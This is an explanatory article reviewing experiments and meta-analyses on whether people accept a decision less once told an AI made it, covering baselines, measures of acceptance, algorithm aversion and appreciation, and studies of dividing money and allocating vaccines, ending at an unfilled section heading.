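# When disclosing AI authorship changes acceptance of an AI's decision

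## What does it mean to accept the same decision less because an AI made it?

People sometimes judge a decision differently once they learn that an artificial intelligence (AI) system made it, even when nothing else about it has changed. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied this reaction since well before chatbots, and they disagree about its size and even its direction. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because researchers measure different things and call them all acceptance.

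In an invented example, a firm divides a £10,000 bonus pool among a sales team of three, giving them £5,000, £3,000 and £2,000. Researchers randomly assign employees to three large groups and show every group this split. They tell one group that a manager chose it, tell another that an AI chose it, and tell the third nothing about who chose it. Then they ask everyone whether they approve of the split.

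The case is not far-fetched. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, and 23% of them worked at firms with software tools for rewarding good performance. (The survey counted simple software as well as AI, so the share of firms where an AI sets bonuses is smaller.)

The label effect is the change in people's judgement of the same decision when only its stated author changes. AI authorship means that an AI system, not a person, made the decision. The label need not match the true author, and many experimenters label a human's decision as an AI's, or the reverse.

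### Less than what?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 64% of employees approve of the split under the manager label, 60% with no label and 52% under the AI label. Approval under the AI label is 12 points lower than under the manager label, but only 8 points lower than with no label. The other 4 points come from the manager label raising approval, and a researcher who ran only the two labelled groups would wrongly attribute them to dislike of AI.

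Both figures are correct, but they apply to different situations. The 12 applies to a firm that plans to move the job from a manager to an AI and announce it, and the 8 to a firm that has been using an AI quietly and now has to tell its staff.

Giving employees no label is an awkward baseline, though, because people guess who made the decision. If the employees given no label judge the split according to their guess, their approval would be 60% if two-thirds assume a manager chose it and one-third assume an AI did (⅔ × 64 + ⅓ × 52 = 60). As AI pay decisions become more common, more people will guess AI, and the no-label figure will fall towards 52% even if nobody's opinion of AI changes.

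The choice of baseline has changed the conclusions of real studies too. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) had 1,203 people rate advertisements and campaign messages written by professional writers, ChatGPT-4, or both together. People who knew that a human expert had written a text were slightly more satisfied with it than people who saw the same text without a label (0.09 points on a seven-point scale), and they would pay about a fifth more for it. Telling people that ChatGPT-4 had written a text made no detectable difference. The gap between the two labels therefore came from people favouring human work. Zhang and Gosline used only truthful labels, so no text appeared under both, and rating advertising copy is very different from accepting a decision about one's pay. But their result is a good reason to distrust any claim of "AI aversion" based only on a comparison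 of two labelled groups.

Sometimes labeling a message as AI-written makes no detectable difference. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written arguments about public policies with an AI label, a human label or no label. It found no significant difference between the three groups in how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

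What people know about the other items also matters. Zhang and Gosline told another group that the texts came from humans, AI or a mixture, but not which was which. Average satisfaction with the human-written texts was 4.80 in that group, compared with 4.93 among people who had heard no mention of AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews findings that when only some items carry a warning label, the unlabelled ones gain credibility. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which an AI label on Airbnb host profiles lowered trust only when readers believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A firm that labels only its AI-made bonus decisions may therefore also change how staff see the unlabelled ones.

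### Keeping the decision fixed

Measuring how people react to an AI label doesn't show whether AI decides well. That requires varying the real source too, which few researchers do. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which a financial services company gave 265 employees performance feedback from either an AI or a human manager, and separately randomised which of the two it named as the source. Some employees therefore got AI feedback under a manager's name, and some got the opposite. Employees who believed the feedback came from an AI performed 5.4% worse than those who believed it came from a manager, while employees who actually got AI feedback performed 12.9% better than those who got a manager's. Comparing only accurately labelled AI and human feedback would have shown a modest overall gain without separating these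 two effects.

In other experiments, the AI and the human make different decisions. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a small workplace inside the video game Minecraft, where human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round and one of the AI managers paid 18. This is a realistic test of AI management as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of the label, because workers might be reacting to the label, the lower pay or the way the AI graded.

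*Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025) is the closest real study to the bonus case. Its 556 participants worked in teams of three under a manager whom the researchers presented as human or as AI. The manager supposedly chose the best player to receive an extra £0.50, but the researchers gave the award at random, so neither kind of manager had better grounds for its choice. Winners then rated every type of manager as fairer than they had before the task, and losers generally rated their manager as less fair. This is the effect of outcome favourability, meaning how good the decision is for the person judging it, and any study of pay has to account for it.

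Cui and Yasseri also presented some managers as male and some as female, and rated fairness fell most among losing participants who had a female AI manager. Reactions to a gendered AI can therefore reflect its gender as well as the AI label. The study had no unlabelled group, so the baseline problem remains.

### Four things that go by the name of acceptance

Saying that an employee accepted an AI's split could mean that they chose the AI to make it, rated the result as fair afterwards, went along with it, or believed the AI was entitled to decide. Researchers have measured all four, often without noting that they differ.

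Choosing and rating can point in opposite directions within one experiment. Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, had pairs of participants earn money in three tasks, after which a third party redistributed it between them. More than 60% of participants wanted an algorithm to do this and not a human. Once they had seen the decisions, they judged the algorithm's to be just as fair as the human ones but were slightly less satisfied with them. So even "rating" covers at least two things. (The label may not deserve all the blame here: the algorithm was crude, and its splits more often matched no recognisable principle of fairness.)

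Another weakness of ratings is that researchers nearly always collect them after people have taken in both the decision and the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that ratings collected this way cannot show whether the label changed what people perceived or what they were willing to say.

Compliance is behaviour. In the bonus case, it would mean taking the money, not appealing and working as hard as before. Most of the evidence that stated attitudes predict behaviour poorly comes from research on advice, where the AI only recommends. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's preference for one kind of adviser did not predict whether or how they used its advice. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspected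 that two lines of forecasting research had reached opposite conclusions because one asked people which forecasts they preferred and the other measured how far people followed the advice.

Behaviour can also be misleading. Chugunova and Luhan describe an experiment by the economist Christina Strobel in which people worked less hard when an automatic system set the performance threshold for a bonus. They apparently expected the automatic threshold to be lower and thought they could get the bonus with less effort, but their behaviour could be mistaken for protest.

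Accepting a decision less can also mean doubting that the decision-maker has the right to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy for political institutions, and both carry over to a firm or an AI. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide. The sociologist Max Weber thought this belief important because it makes obedience more stable than self-interest or habit can. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker really is entitled to decide. Surveys can establish perceived legitimacy, but even a 90% approval rate would not settle the moral question of whether the decision-maker has that right.

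One person can easily score high on some of these and low on others. The employee who got £2,000, for example, suspected her manager of having favourites, so she voted for the AI in advance on grounds of procedural fairness, which is how fair the way of reaching a decision is, apart from its result. She rates the split as poor because she had expected £3,000, but she doesn't appeal because she would lose more by appealing than she could gain. She also thinks the firm had no right to leave people's pay to software. These responses are consistent because each has different grounds. A study that recorded only one of them would report her as a supporter or an opponent of AI decisions, depending on which one it recorded.

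### What the label leaves out

"An AI made this decision" can mean that the AI decided alone, that it advised a manager who then decided, or that its decision stood unless a manager reviewing it stepped in. A manager is clearly the author of the decision only when they weigh the AI's advice and then decide. Review is harder to classify, because a reviewer who approves every decision adds little to an AI deciding alone.

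These differences are visible in the decisions themselves. In the Minecraft workplace, human managers who received the AI's recommendation paid an average of 26 cents a round, much closer to the unaided managers' 29 cents than to the AI's 18 cents. It would be wrong to call the 26 cents an AI's decision, and evidence about how people react to AI advice does not automatically apply to decisions an AI makes.

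Telling people who made a decision is also different from explaining how it was made. "An AI chose this split" doesn't tell people that the split follows each person's sales over the past year, a method a manager could also have used. *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?* (Schlicker, Langer and colleagues, 2021) varied the decision-maker (automated or human) and the explanation separately in a study of healthcare scheduling. If researchers explain the AI's method but not the manager's, a difference in ratings could come from either the decision-maker or the explanation.

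Labels often also imply something about quality. The policy messages were labeled as coming from "an expert AI model" or "a human policy expert", and Zhang and Gosline told their readers that the human writers worked for one of the world's best consulting firms. An employee who hears only that "the system" set her bonus gets no such assurance of quality.

### Who answers, and how large is a gap?

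A decision subject is someone the decision affects, such as the employee with £2,000. An observer judges the split from outside and neither gains nor loses money from it. *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, a review of research on workplace decisions, treats the two as separate groups. Results from observers may not hold for people whose own pay is at stake.

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition, as in the bonus case. In a within-subjects design, each participant judges several conditions. This requires fewer people, but it encourages them to compare the labels and may lead them to guess what the researchers are testing. The choice of design does not always matter. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people favoured algorithmic advice whether they saw it next to human advice or on its own.

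Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a gap into Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these thresholds arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter greatly even at 0.1. At a d of 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. On a standard conversion from percentages, the invented 12-point gap is a d of about 0.27 and the 8-point gap about 0.18.

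### What to tell people, and what their approval proves

An employer who expects to lose 8 points of approval by naming the AI has a motive to keep quiet, but employees have an interest in knowing who sets their pay. Tong and colleagues describe this conflict in performance feedback, where a company that discloses its AI gives up part of the benefit, yet employees have a right to know that machines are monitoring them. This raises the question of what people should be told, and whether the answer changes if telling them makes them less willing to accept a good decision.

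The other practical question is which kind of approval to use as evidence. People's approval is one way to check whether an AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it acts on values and intentions that people endorse. Suppose an AI really chose the bonus split. The 60% is then blind approval, from people who do not know whether an AI or a person decided. The 52% is informed approval, from people who have been told the truth about who decided. The 64% is neither, because the researchers misled the people who gave it. A developer could quote any of the three as the share of employees who approve of what the AI did.

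## Do people on average prefer human or AI judgement?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and concluded that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts. The experts were sceptical. According to Logg and colleagues, anecdotes like this led to the common belief that people distrust algorithms, which nobody tested properly for decades.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known test. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done, using data from the students' applications. Each participant chose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Before choosing, one group practised on 15 students and saw how accurate its own predictions were, another saw how accurate the model's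 were, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

Human predictions had 15–29% more error than the model's in the MBA task, and 90–97% more in a second task about airline traffic in US states. But people who had seen the model perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw the model beat the human, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a prediction exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

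Participants in the paper who had not seen the model make mistakes either preferred it to the human or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that the paper therefore doesn't show that people trust humans more than computers in general, although other researchers have cited it as evidence of this.

Their own experiments tested how people treat an algorithm before they have seen it err. In the simplest, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from participants in an earlier study. (Both were true, because the algorithm averaged those participants' guesses.) Each person's score was the fraction of the distance they moved from their first guess towards the advice, so someone who went from 143 pounds to 152 had covered 9 of the 20 pounds and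 scored 0.45. The average score was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label (d = 0.42).

This is a label effect in favour of the algorithm. It appeared again when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

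Another experiment repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's past results. Given a choice between the model's estimate and another participant's, 88% tied their bonus to the model's. When the alternative was their own estimate, the share fell to 66%, so some apparent distrust of algorithms may be confidence in one's own judgement. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

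The two papers are compatible, because people can start out favouring an algorithm and lose confidence quickly once it errs. But both measured whose prediction people would use, and no participant in either was affected by a decision that an algorithm had made about them.

### Which tasks people would leave to an AI

Several teams have since run meta-analyses, which convert the experiments' results to a common scale and average them. Below, a positive d means people favoured the AI, and a negative d means they favoured the human.

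Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed a capability–personalization framework, in which people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. People favoured AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans when either did not (d = −0.50).

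The −0.50 figure covers only tasks that failed at least one of the two conditions, so it is not the overall average. In one version of the analysis in the paper's supplement, about a quarter of the effect sizes came from tasks that met both conditions. Weighting 0.27 and −0.50 in that proportion gives an overall average of roughly −0.3.

People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales and dating a painting, according to MIT Sloan. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that they also favour it for detecting fraud, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses, where they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances. Employees might be happy for an AI to divide the bonus pool by sales figures alone, but less happy if they think the split should allow for a colleague's illness or a difficult sales territory.

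The supplement supports the idea that meeting one condition is not enough for people to prefer AI. With outliers removed, d was −0.43 for tasks where AI seemed capable but people wanted personal treatment, and −0.47 for tasks where AI seemed less capable but people didn't need personal treatment. Qin and colleagues also tried sorting tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but this didn't reliably identify the tasks on which people prefer AI.

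One weakness is that coders rated capability and personalization, not the people in the original experiments. The oldest experiments date from 2000, and their participants may have had a very different idea of what a computer can do. The framework also leaves a lot unexplained. Even for tasks that met both conditions, the supplement estimates that 80% of new studies would find a d between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion. People also have other reasons to prefer a machine. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that tourists' aversion weakens or even reverses in highly embarrassing situations, where it helps that an AI won't judge them.

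Qin and colleagues tested several moderators, meaning features of a study that go with larger or smaller effects:

- Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body.
- It was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour.
- It was stronger in between-subjects designs, and in countries with low unemployment.
- Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

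The finding on attitudes and behaviour suggests that people are more willing to speak well of an AI than to use it, so surveys may overstate how willing they are to use one.

### A small aversion that has shrunk

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a small average aversion to AI by the usual convention (d = −0.21), across 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants, mostly in research on consumers. The studies vary so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular case. According to the team's published statistical output, a new study might find an effect anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78, which is from strong aversion to strong appreciation.

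The aversion to AI has weakened over time. The average was −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019, and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. Ratings of AI's competence or performance rose from −0.31 to 0.02, which is effectively no difference from humans. People still liked AI less than humans and were less inclined to choose it, though these effects also shrank, to −0.17 for feelings and −0.19 for behaviour.

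*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela works, dates much of the change to the period since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The newest studies in the set came out in 2023, so the data offer little evidence about those years. Researchers may also have moved to tasks where people mind AI less, which would produce a similar trend even if attitudes hadn't changed.

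Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also found a small and shrinking reluctance. The average effect was −0.15, based on 287 effect sizes and 119,358 people. After they adjusted for other differences between studies, acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. At that pace the gap would close in seven or eight years, but the pace may not hold. The meta-analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

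They conflict on some details. Qin and colleagues found people warmer towards robots than towards other AI, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots (−0.83, though from only 13 effect sizes). Li and colleagues found no significant difference between attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) in a direct comparison. After they adjusted for other features of the studies, however, acceptance was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour rather than attitudes, which agrees with Qin and colleagues' result.

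Li and colleagues and Zehnle agree more closely that people accept an AI less when it decides than when it advises. Li and colleagues found acceptance 0.34 lower when an AI carried out the task itself than when it gave optional advice. In Zehnle's output, d was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. Evidence about advice therefore probably understates how negatively people react to AI authorship. Li and colleagues also found lower acceptance for tasks that involve moral judgement, such as hiring and court decisions, and dividing pay is plausibly such a task.

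### How much comes from the way researchers ask?

Zehnle and colleagues call resistance to AI "often an artifact of how researchers study it". The strongest support for this is that the result depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Around four-fifths of their effect sizes compared AI with a human expert, and these averaged −0.27. Comparisons with non-experts averaged 0.01. This helps explain the appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, because most of the human advice in their work came from ordinary participants.

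Whether to call that an artefact depends on who would otherwise do the job. A patient who would otherwise see a doctor is right to compare the AI with an expert, so an experiment that replaces the doctor with a random stranger would make the AI look more acceptable than it is.

Aversion also varied with the design of the experiment, and was twice as large when the same people judged both the AI and the human (−0.38) as when separate groups did (−0.19). But Li and colleagues found no effect of design, which weakens the case for discounting some of the older findings on this basis.

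Zehnle and colleagues also report that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but their individual comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was slightly smaller when participants had money at stake (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers observed actual behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), but neither difference was statistically significant. Field studies showed no less aversion than the rest, and supplied only 21 of the 440 effect sizes. Li and colleagues provide better evidence for the effect of money, having found acceptance 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra, for example by being accurate.

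The belief that AI does worse work explains only part of whatever aversion remains. The effect was d = −0.53 where Zehnle's team classed the AI as performing worse than the human, but it was still −0.23 where they classed the two as equal.

### A market test with current models

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies, with 1,025 Americans in total, of people spending real money on products made with recent AI. Some participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI came up with the idea and passed it to the same agent. Buyers tried each game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of a plain version. A computer then drew a random price, and they bought the game only if the price was below their maximum, so they had no reason to misstate its value to them.

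Some buyers were told whether a human or an AI had designed each game. Those who weren't told would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones, and those who were told would pay 6.0 cents more. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.79).

This is not because uninformed buyers had already worked out who designed each game, or because informed buyers overlooked the label. In the study that asked them, uninformed buyers put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human-designed ones. Informed buyers correctly recalled who had designed 93% of the games.

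Disclosure could still have lowered what buyers paid for the AI's games by several cents without the experiment detecting it, because the result's p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way. The "human" games were also made by people using an AI, and buyers knew this. The experiment therefore compared AI alone with a person assisted by AI, and buyers who dislike AI altogether could not choose a game made without it. It does show that people who know an AI designed something will still pay more for it if they like it better.

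### Few of these studies have losers

Most of the research behind the averages, like the computer game, involves situations very different from dividing a bonus pool. The studies in Qin's supplement are largely about advice, services, hiring, news and medicine. In Li and colleagues' data, the outcome affected anyone besides the user in only 33 of 287 effect sizes, and only seven came from real-world settings. In Zehnle's output, business and management had one of the least negative averages (−0.12), while social welfare, which is closer to dividing scarce resources, had one of the most negative (−0.40). But the social welfare figure comes from just 15 effect sizes.

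Many of the studies also concern systems far weaker than today's. Qin's set runs from 2000 to 2022, so someone who distrusted the computer in an early experiment may have been right. Even a perfectly measured average from those years would reflect both people's attitudes to AI and the faults of the AI they had in mind.

Pooling can also hide differences between the winners and losers of a decision. In the invented split, giving more to one employee leaves less for the others. An AI label might leave the person with £5,000 untroubled and make the person with £2,000 furious, or it might make the loser feel less insulted because no manager had picked a favourite. A single average would combine these reactions, and could be near zero even if people had strong but opposite reactions. A study of the label effect therefore has to report results for winners and losers separately.

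## Do people rate a division of money or resources lower when an AI made it?

In Chugunova and Luhan's redistribution experiment, the raters judged divisions of money they had earned themselves, so they had something to lose. Nearly all of them were students in Hamburg.

They earned it as tokens in three short tasks:

- **Luck:** winning a coin toss paid 100 tokens.
- **Effort:** counting the zeros in two grids of ones and zeros within 15 seconds paid 100 tokens per grid.
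- **Talent:** solving one puzzle from the Raven test, which measures reasoning ability, paid 100 tokens.

Each token would convert to between 1 and 6 cents, depending on its kind. Nobody learned the rates until the end, so participants had no reason to treat any kind as unimportant.

The experimenters then put participants in pairs and showed both people what each had earned. A third party decided, separately for each kind of token, whether to leave the tokens with whoever had earned them, share them evenly or give them all to one person. Keeping the kinds separate makes it possible to tell which idea of fairness a division follows. There were four:

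| Principle | Luck tokens | Talent tokens | Effort tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Share | Share | Share |
| Choice egalitarian | Share | Share | Earner keeps |
| Meritocratic | Share | Earner keeps | Earner keeps |
| Libertarian | Earner keeps | Earner keeps | Earner keeps |

Some divisions fit none of these principles. For example, it is hard to find a principle that justifies sharing out what someone earned by counting zeros but letting the winner of a coin toss keep everything.

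### How the algorithm decided what was fair

To build the algorithm, Chugunova and Luhan asked 506 people in the UK and Germany how they would fairly divide the tokens of hypothetical pairs. The algorithm then chose each division with a probability equal to the share of respondents who had chosen it. For example, when one person had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76.48% of respondents left the tokens alone and 21.94% split them evenly, so the algorithm used those probabilities. Two pairs with identical earnings could therefore get different divisions.

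The algorithm also drew separately for each kind of token, so it could combine an egalitarian's answer on effort with a libertarian's on luck. As a result, 13% of its divisions fit no principle, compared with 3% of the human ones. The algorithm was much cruder than a current language model, and the experiment predates ChatGPT.

Participants did not know about the random draws. They read that the algorithm would apply the "decision patterns" of several hundred survey respondents to find a fair distribution. The alternative was an anonymous person with no stake in the result, who received a flat €10 and was told to "make a fair decision".

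### Why did most people choose the algorithm?

Each participant chose a decision-maker six times, with a new random partner each time. If the partners disagreed, the computer picked one partner's choice at random. Participants chose the algorithm 63.25% of the time (296 of 468 choices) when nobody knew more about the other people involved than their earnings.

One possible explanation is that people feared human favouritism. Chugunova and Luhan tested this by asking everyone, including the human decision-makers, which of two paintings they preferred. Earlier research had found that people sometimes favour others who share even a trivial taste. In one version of the experiment the choices stayed secret, and in the other the pair and the decision-maker knew one another's choices.

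Revealing the paintings made almost no difference, and the algorithm's share was 63.89%. It was 64.63% among people who had reason to expect the human to favour their partner, and 63.41% among those who could expect the human to favour them. (The human decision-makers did not in fact favour people who shared their taste.)

People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human decision-maker over the algorithm. That choice was likely to leave them with fewer tokens, because the human decision-makers divided the tokens more evenly than the algorithm did.

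The algorithm was described as applying the pooled opinions of several hundred people, while the alternative was the opinion of one stranger. Participants may therefore have preferred the pooled opinions without caring whether a computer or a person applied them. Chugunova and Luhan reply that participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choice, so fear of getting one eccentric stranger probably doesn't explain it. But someone could also think, regardless of risk, that several hundred people have a better claim than one to say what is fair. Offering participants a human who had to follow the same survey would have separated a preference for the algorithm from a preference for pooled opinions.

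### Ratings after the result

Participants saw what had happened to their tokens only after all six rounds. For each pair they had been in, they learned who had decided and how the tokens were divided, then rated on seven-point scales how happy they were with the division and how fair it was. One of the six pairs, chosen at random, determined their pay.

Chugunova and Luhan used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a decision moved these ratings when the other features stayed the same. It compared each participant's ratings with that same participant's other ratings, so a person who gave everyone low marks would not distort the result. The main estimates, in points on the seven-point scale, were:

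| Feature of the decision | Satisfaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A human made it | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| The rater lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| It fit none of the four principles | −0.78 | −1.38 |

People rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than AI decisions. For fairness ratings, this difference was roughly a quarter the size of the effect of losing tokens and a sixth the size of the effect of an unprincipled division.

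The evidence that people found the algorithm's decisions less fair is also shaky. The fairness gap of +0.24 narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. When an analysis added people who had been given a decision-maker without any choice, the gaps shrank to 0.17 for satisfaction and 0.12 for fairness, and the fairness gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. The equal fairness ratings mentioned earlier come from Chugunova and Luhan's 2022 working paper, but the published version reports lower ratings for the algorithm on both fairness and satisfaction. Public Choice, which published the article in 2025, also printed a short correction to it in the same issue, which is worth checking before reusing the exact figures.

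The more tokens people gained, the happier they were, but they did not rate the division as any fairer. Those who came out behind rated it as much less fair.

Before learning the results, people said what they would consider a fair division for each pair. How far the actual division departed from this had no detectable effect on their fairness ratings. Someone who favored equal shares could accept a division based on merit as fair, but people did not accept divisions that followed no principle.

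Participants seem to have punished unprincipled divisions about equally whether a human or the algorithm made them. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people forgave a human's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. But only 3% of the human decisions were unprincipled, so the comparison uses very few cases and could easily miss a real difference.

Chugunova and Luhan also estimate the effect separately for people who lost tokens and people who did not, which few studies do. Among people who had not lost tokens, satisfaction was 0.37 points higher when a human had decided. Among those who had, satisfaction was about the same whether a human or an AI had decided (0.37 − 0.43 = −0.06). One reading is that people enjoy a good result more when it comes from a person, but find a bad result equally annoying either way. However, the difference between the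 groups is statistically weak, and it was much smaller in the larger sample that included people who could not choose the decision-maker.

### The divisions were not identical

The quarter-point gap could reflect the divisions themselves as well as the label, because the humans and the algorithm divided the tokens differently. The humans were more egalitarian with every kind of token and more consistent. Chugunova and Luhan adjusted for these differences statistically, but they did not show people the same division under both labels.

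The adjustment matters because the algorithm made unprincipled divisions more often than the humans did, by 10 percentage points, and people rated such divisions 1.38 points less fair. This alone would lower the algorithm's average fairness rating by about 0.14 points, even if nobody cared who had decided. The quarter-point gap remains after adjusting for this and the other measured differences.

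The remainder can be attributed to the label only if the regression captured everything else people cared about in the divisions. It included the tokens people gained or lost, the final gap between partners, the distance from the rater's own idea of fairness and whether the division fit a principle. These are good controls, but the regression assumes that each one affects ratings in a simple way, and someone might mind losing their first 100 tokens far more than their second 100. A stricter test would compare ratings only where a human and the algorithm had divided the same starting tokens in the same way.

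Chugunova and Luhan are optimistic that more sophisticated algorithms, which apply a principle consistently, would overcome the drop in satisfaction. Their regression gives less reason for optimism because it already accounts for inconsistency. A perfectly consistent algorithm would avoid the penalty for unprincipled divisions, but the quarter-point gap could remain. If that gap comes from some other flaw in the divisions, a better algorithm might close it.

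### Vaccines for prisoners

Lünich and Kieslich (2022) compared how people judged the same vaccine allocation plans when they were attributed to experts or to a computer system. They surveyed 1,602 people in Germany in March and April 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce and a standing commission of experts, the STIKO, recommended who should get them first. Each respondent read that either the STIKO or a computer system had drawn up a plan, and that it put either teachers or prisoners first.

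Teachers and prisoners were both at high risk of infection, but respondents rated them differently when asked, before reading the scenario, how they would feel about early vaccination for various groups. On a five-point scale, teachers averaged 4.31 and prisoners 2.09.

Putting prisoners first lowered the decision's perceived legitimacy by 0.66 points on a five-point scale, from about 3.3 to 2.7. Perceived legitimacy hardly depended on who had decided, with estimates of 3.39 for the STIKO and 3.36 for the computer system (d of about 0.03). With around 800 people per label, the margin of error on a difference like this is roughly 0.1 either way, so the experiment is good evidence against even a modest label effect in this case.

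This is more striking because the human alternative was a commission of experts, the STIKO, and Zehnle and colleagues found the most aversion to AI when it was compared with experts. The STIKO may have been controversial by the spring of 2021, since respondents trusted it only slightly more than the computer system (2.93 against 2.77 out of 5).

The experiment doesn't show whether an AI label makes people react worse to an unpopular decision. Lünich and Kieslich tested whether trust in the decision-maker softens the reaction to a disliked allocation, and found that it didn't for either the STIKO or the computer. But the model they used to compare the two applies the same 0.66-point drop in legitimacy to both for putting prisoners first, so it can't show whether the computer lost more than the STIKO.

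The measure of legitimacy also covers more than whether respondents think the decision-maker is entitled to decide. Respondents rated how far they accepted, agreed with, were satisfied with and recognised the decision. Someone who thinks the STIKO has the right to set priorities, but that prisoners should wait, would score low on at least two of these. Much of the 0.66 may therefore reflect disagreement with the decision.

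Lünich and Kieslich describe two vaccine algorithms that caused anger. At Stanford's medical centre in California, an algorithm included only a few frontline doctors in the first batch, reportedly because it considered staff members' ages but not their exposure to COVID-19 patients. The hospital's medical residents protested. In Bavaria, a system ranked people by age but gave younger people in the risk group a random score between 80 and 100, so 80-year-olds ranked behind almost all of them and few got appointments. Both allocations were bad, and people might have been just as angry if a committee had made them. Testing whether people object to the AI itself therefore requires holding the allocation fixed.

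### Liking the decision-maker and liking the decision

Respondents who trusted AI in general were much more likely to think that computer systems could help distribute vaccines. But how much they trusted the particular decision-maker was not detectably related to how legitimate they found its plan. Similarly, Chugunova and Luhan found that people who got the decision-maker they had chosen rated its decisions no higher than people who did not.

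These results help explain why people can choose an algorithm and then rate its decisions lower than a human's. Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose using only descriptions of how the human and the algorithm would decide, but by the time they rated a decision, they could see how many tokens they had lost and whether the division made sense. Similarly, if a firm polls its staff before letting an AI set bonuses, their answers may be a poor guide to how they will feel once they see their bonuses.

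*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* found that a sample of people in the UK supported using AI to allocate donor livers. Most said it would not make them less likely to donate their own organs, and they considered accuracy more important than empathy or being able to interpret the system. This is evidence that people will not always reject an opaque system for a life-or-death decision. But the participants were judging a policy, and a patient who has just been passed over for a liver may see it differently.

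Studies also differ in the human alternative to the AI. Chugunova and Luhan used a single stranger, and Lünich and Kieslich used a national commission. Institutions that have to ration something often use neither. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked parents about algorithms for allocating scarce resources in schools, and compared these algorithms with administrative rules, lotteries, petitions and professional judgement. An effect of the AI label measured against a stranger may not hold against a lottery, because a lottery is just as impersonal as an algorithm.

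All of these studies involved small or imaginary stakes. Chugunova and Luhan's participants earned an average of €8.72, and Lünich and Kieslich's respondents judged a fictional plan, though they were living through a real shortage. Larger stakes could weaken or strengthen the effect of the AI label. People with a month's pay at risk might focus on the amount and barely notice who set it, or they might insist on a person they can argue with.

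## When do people tolerate a worse result from an AI?

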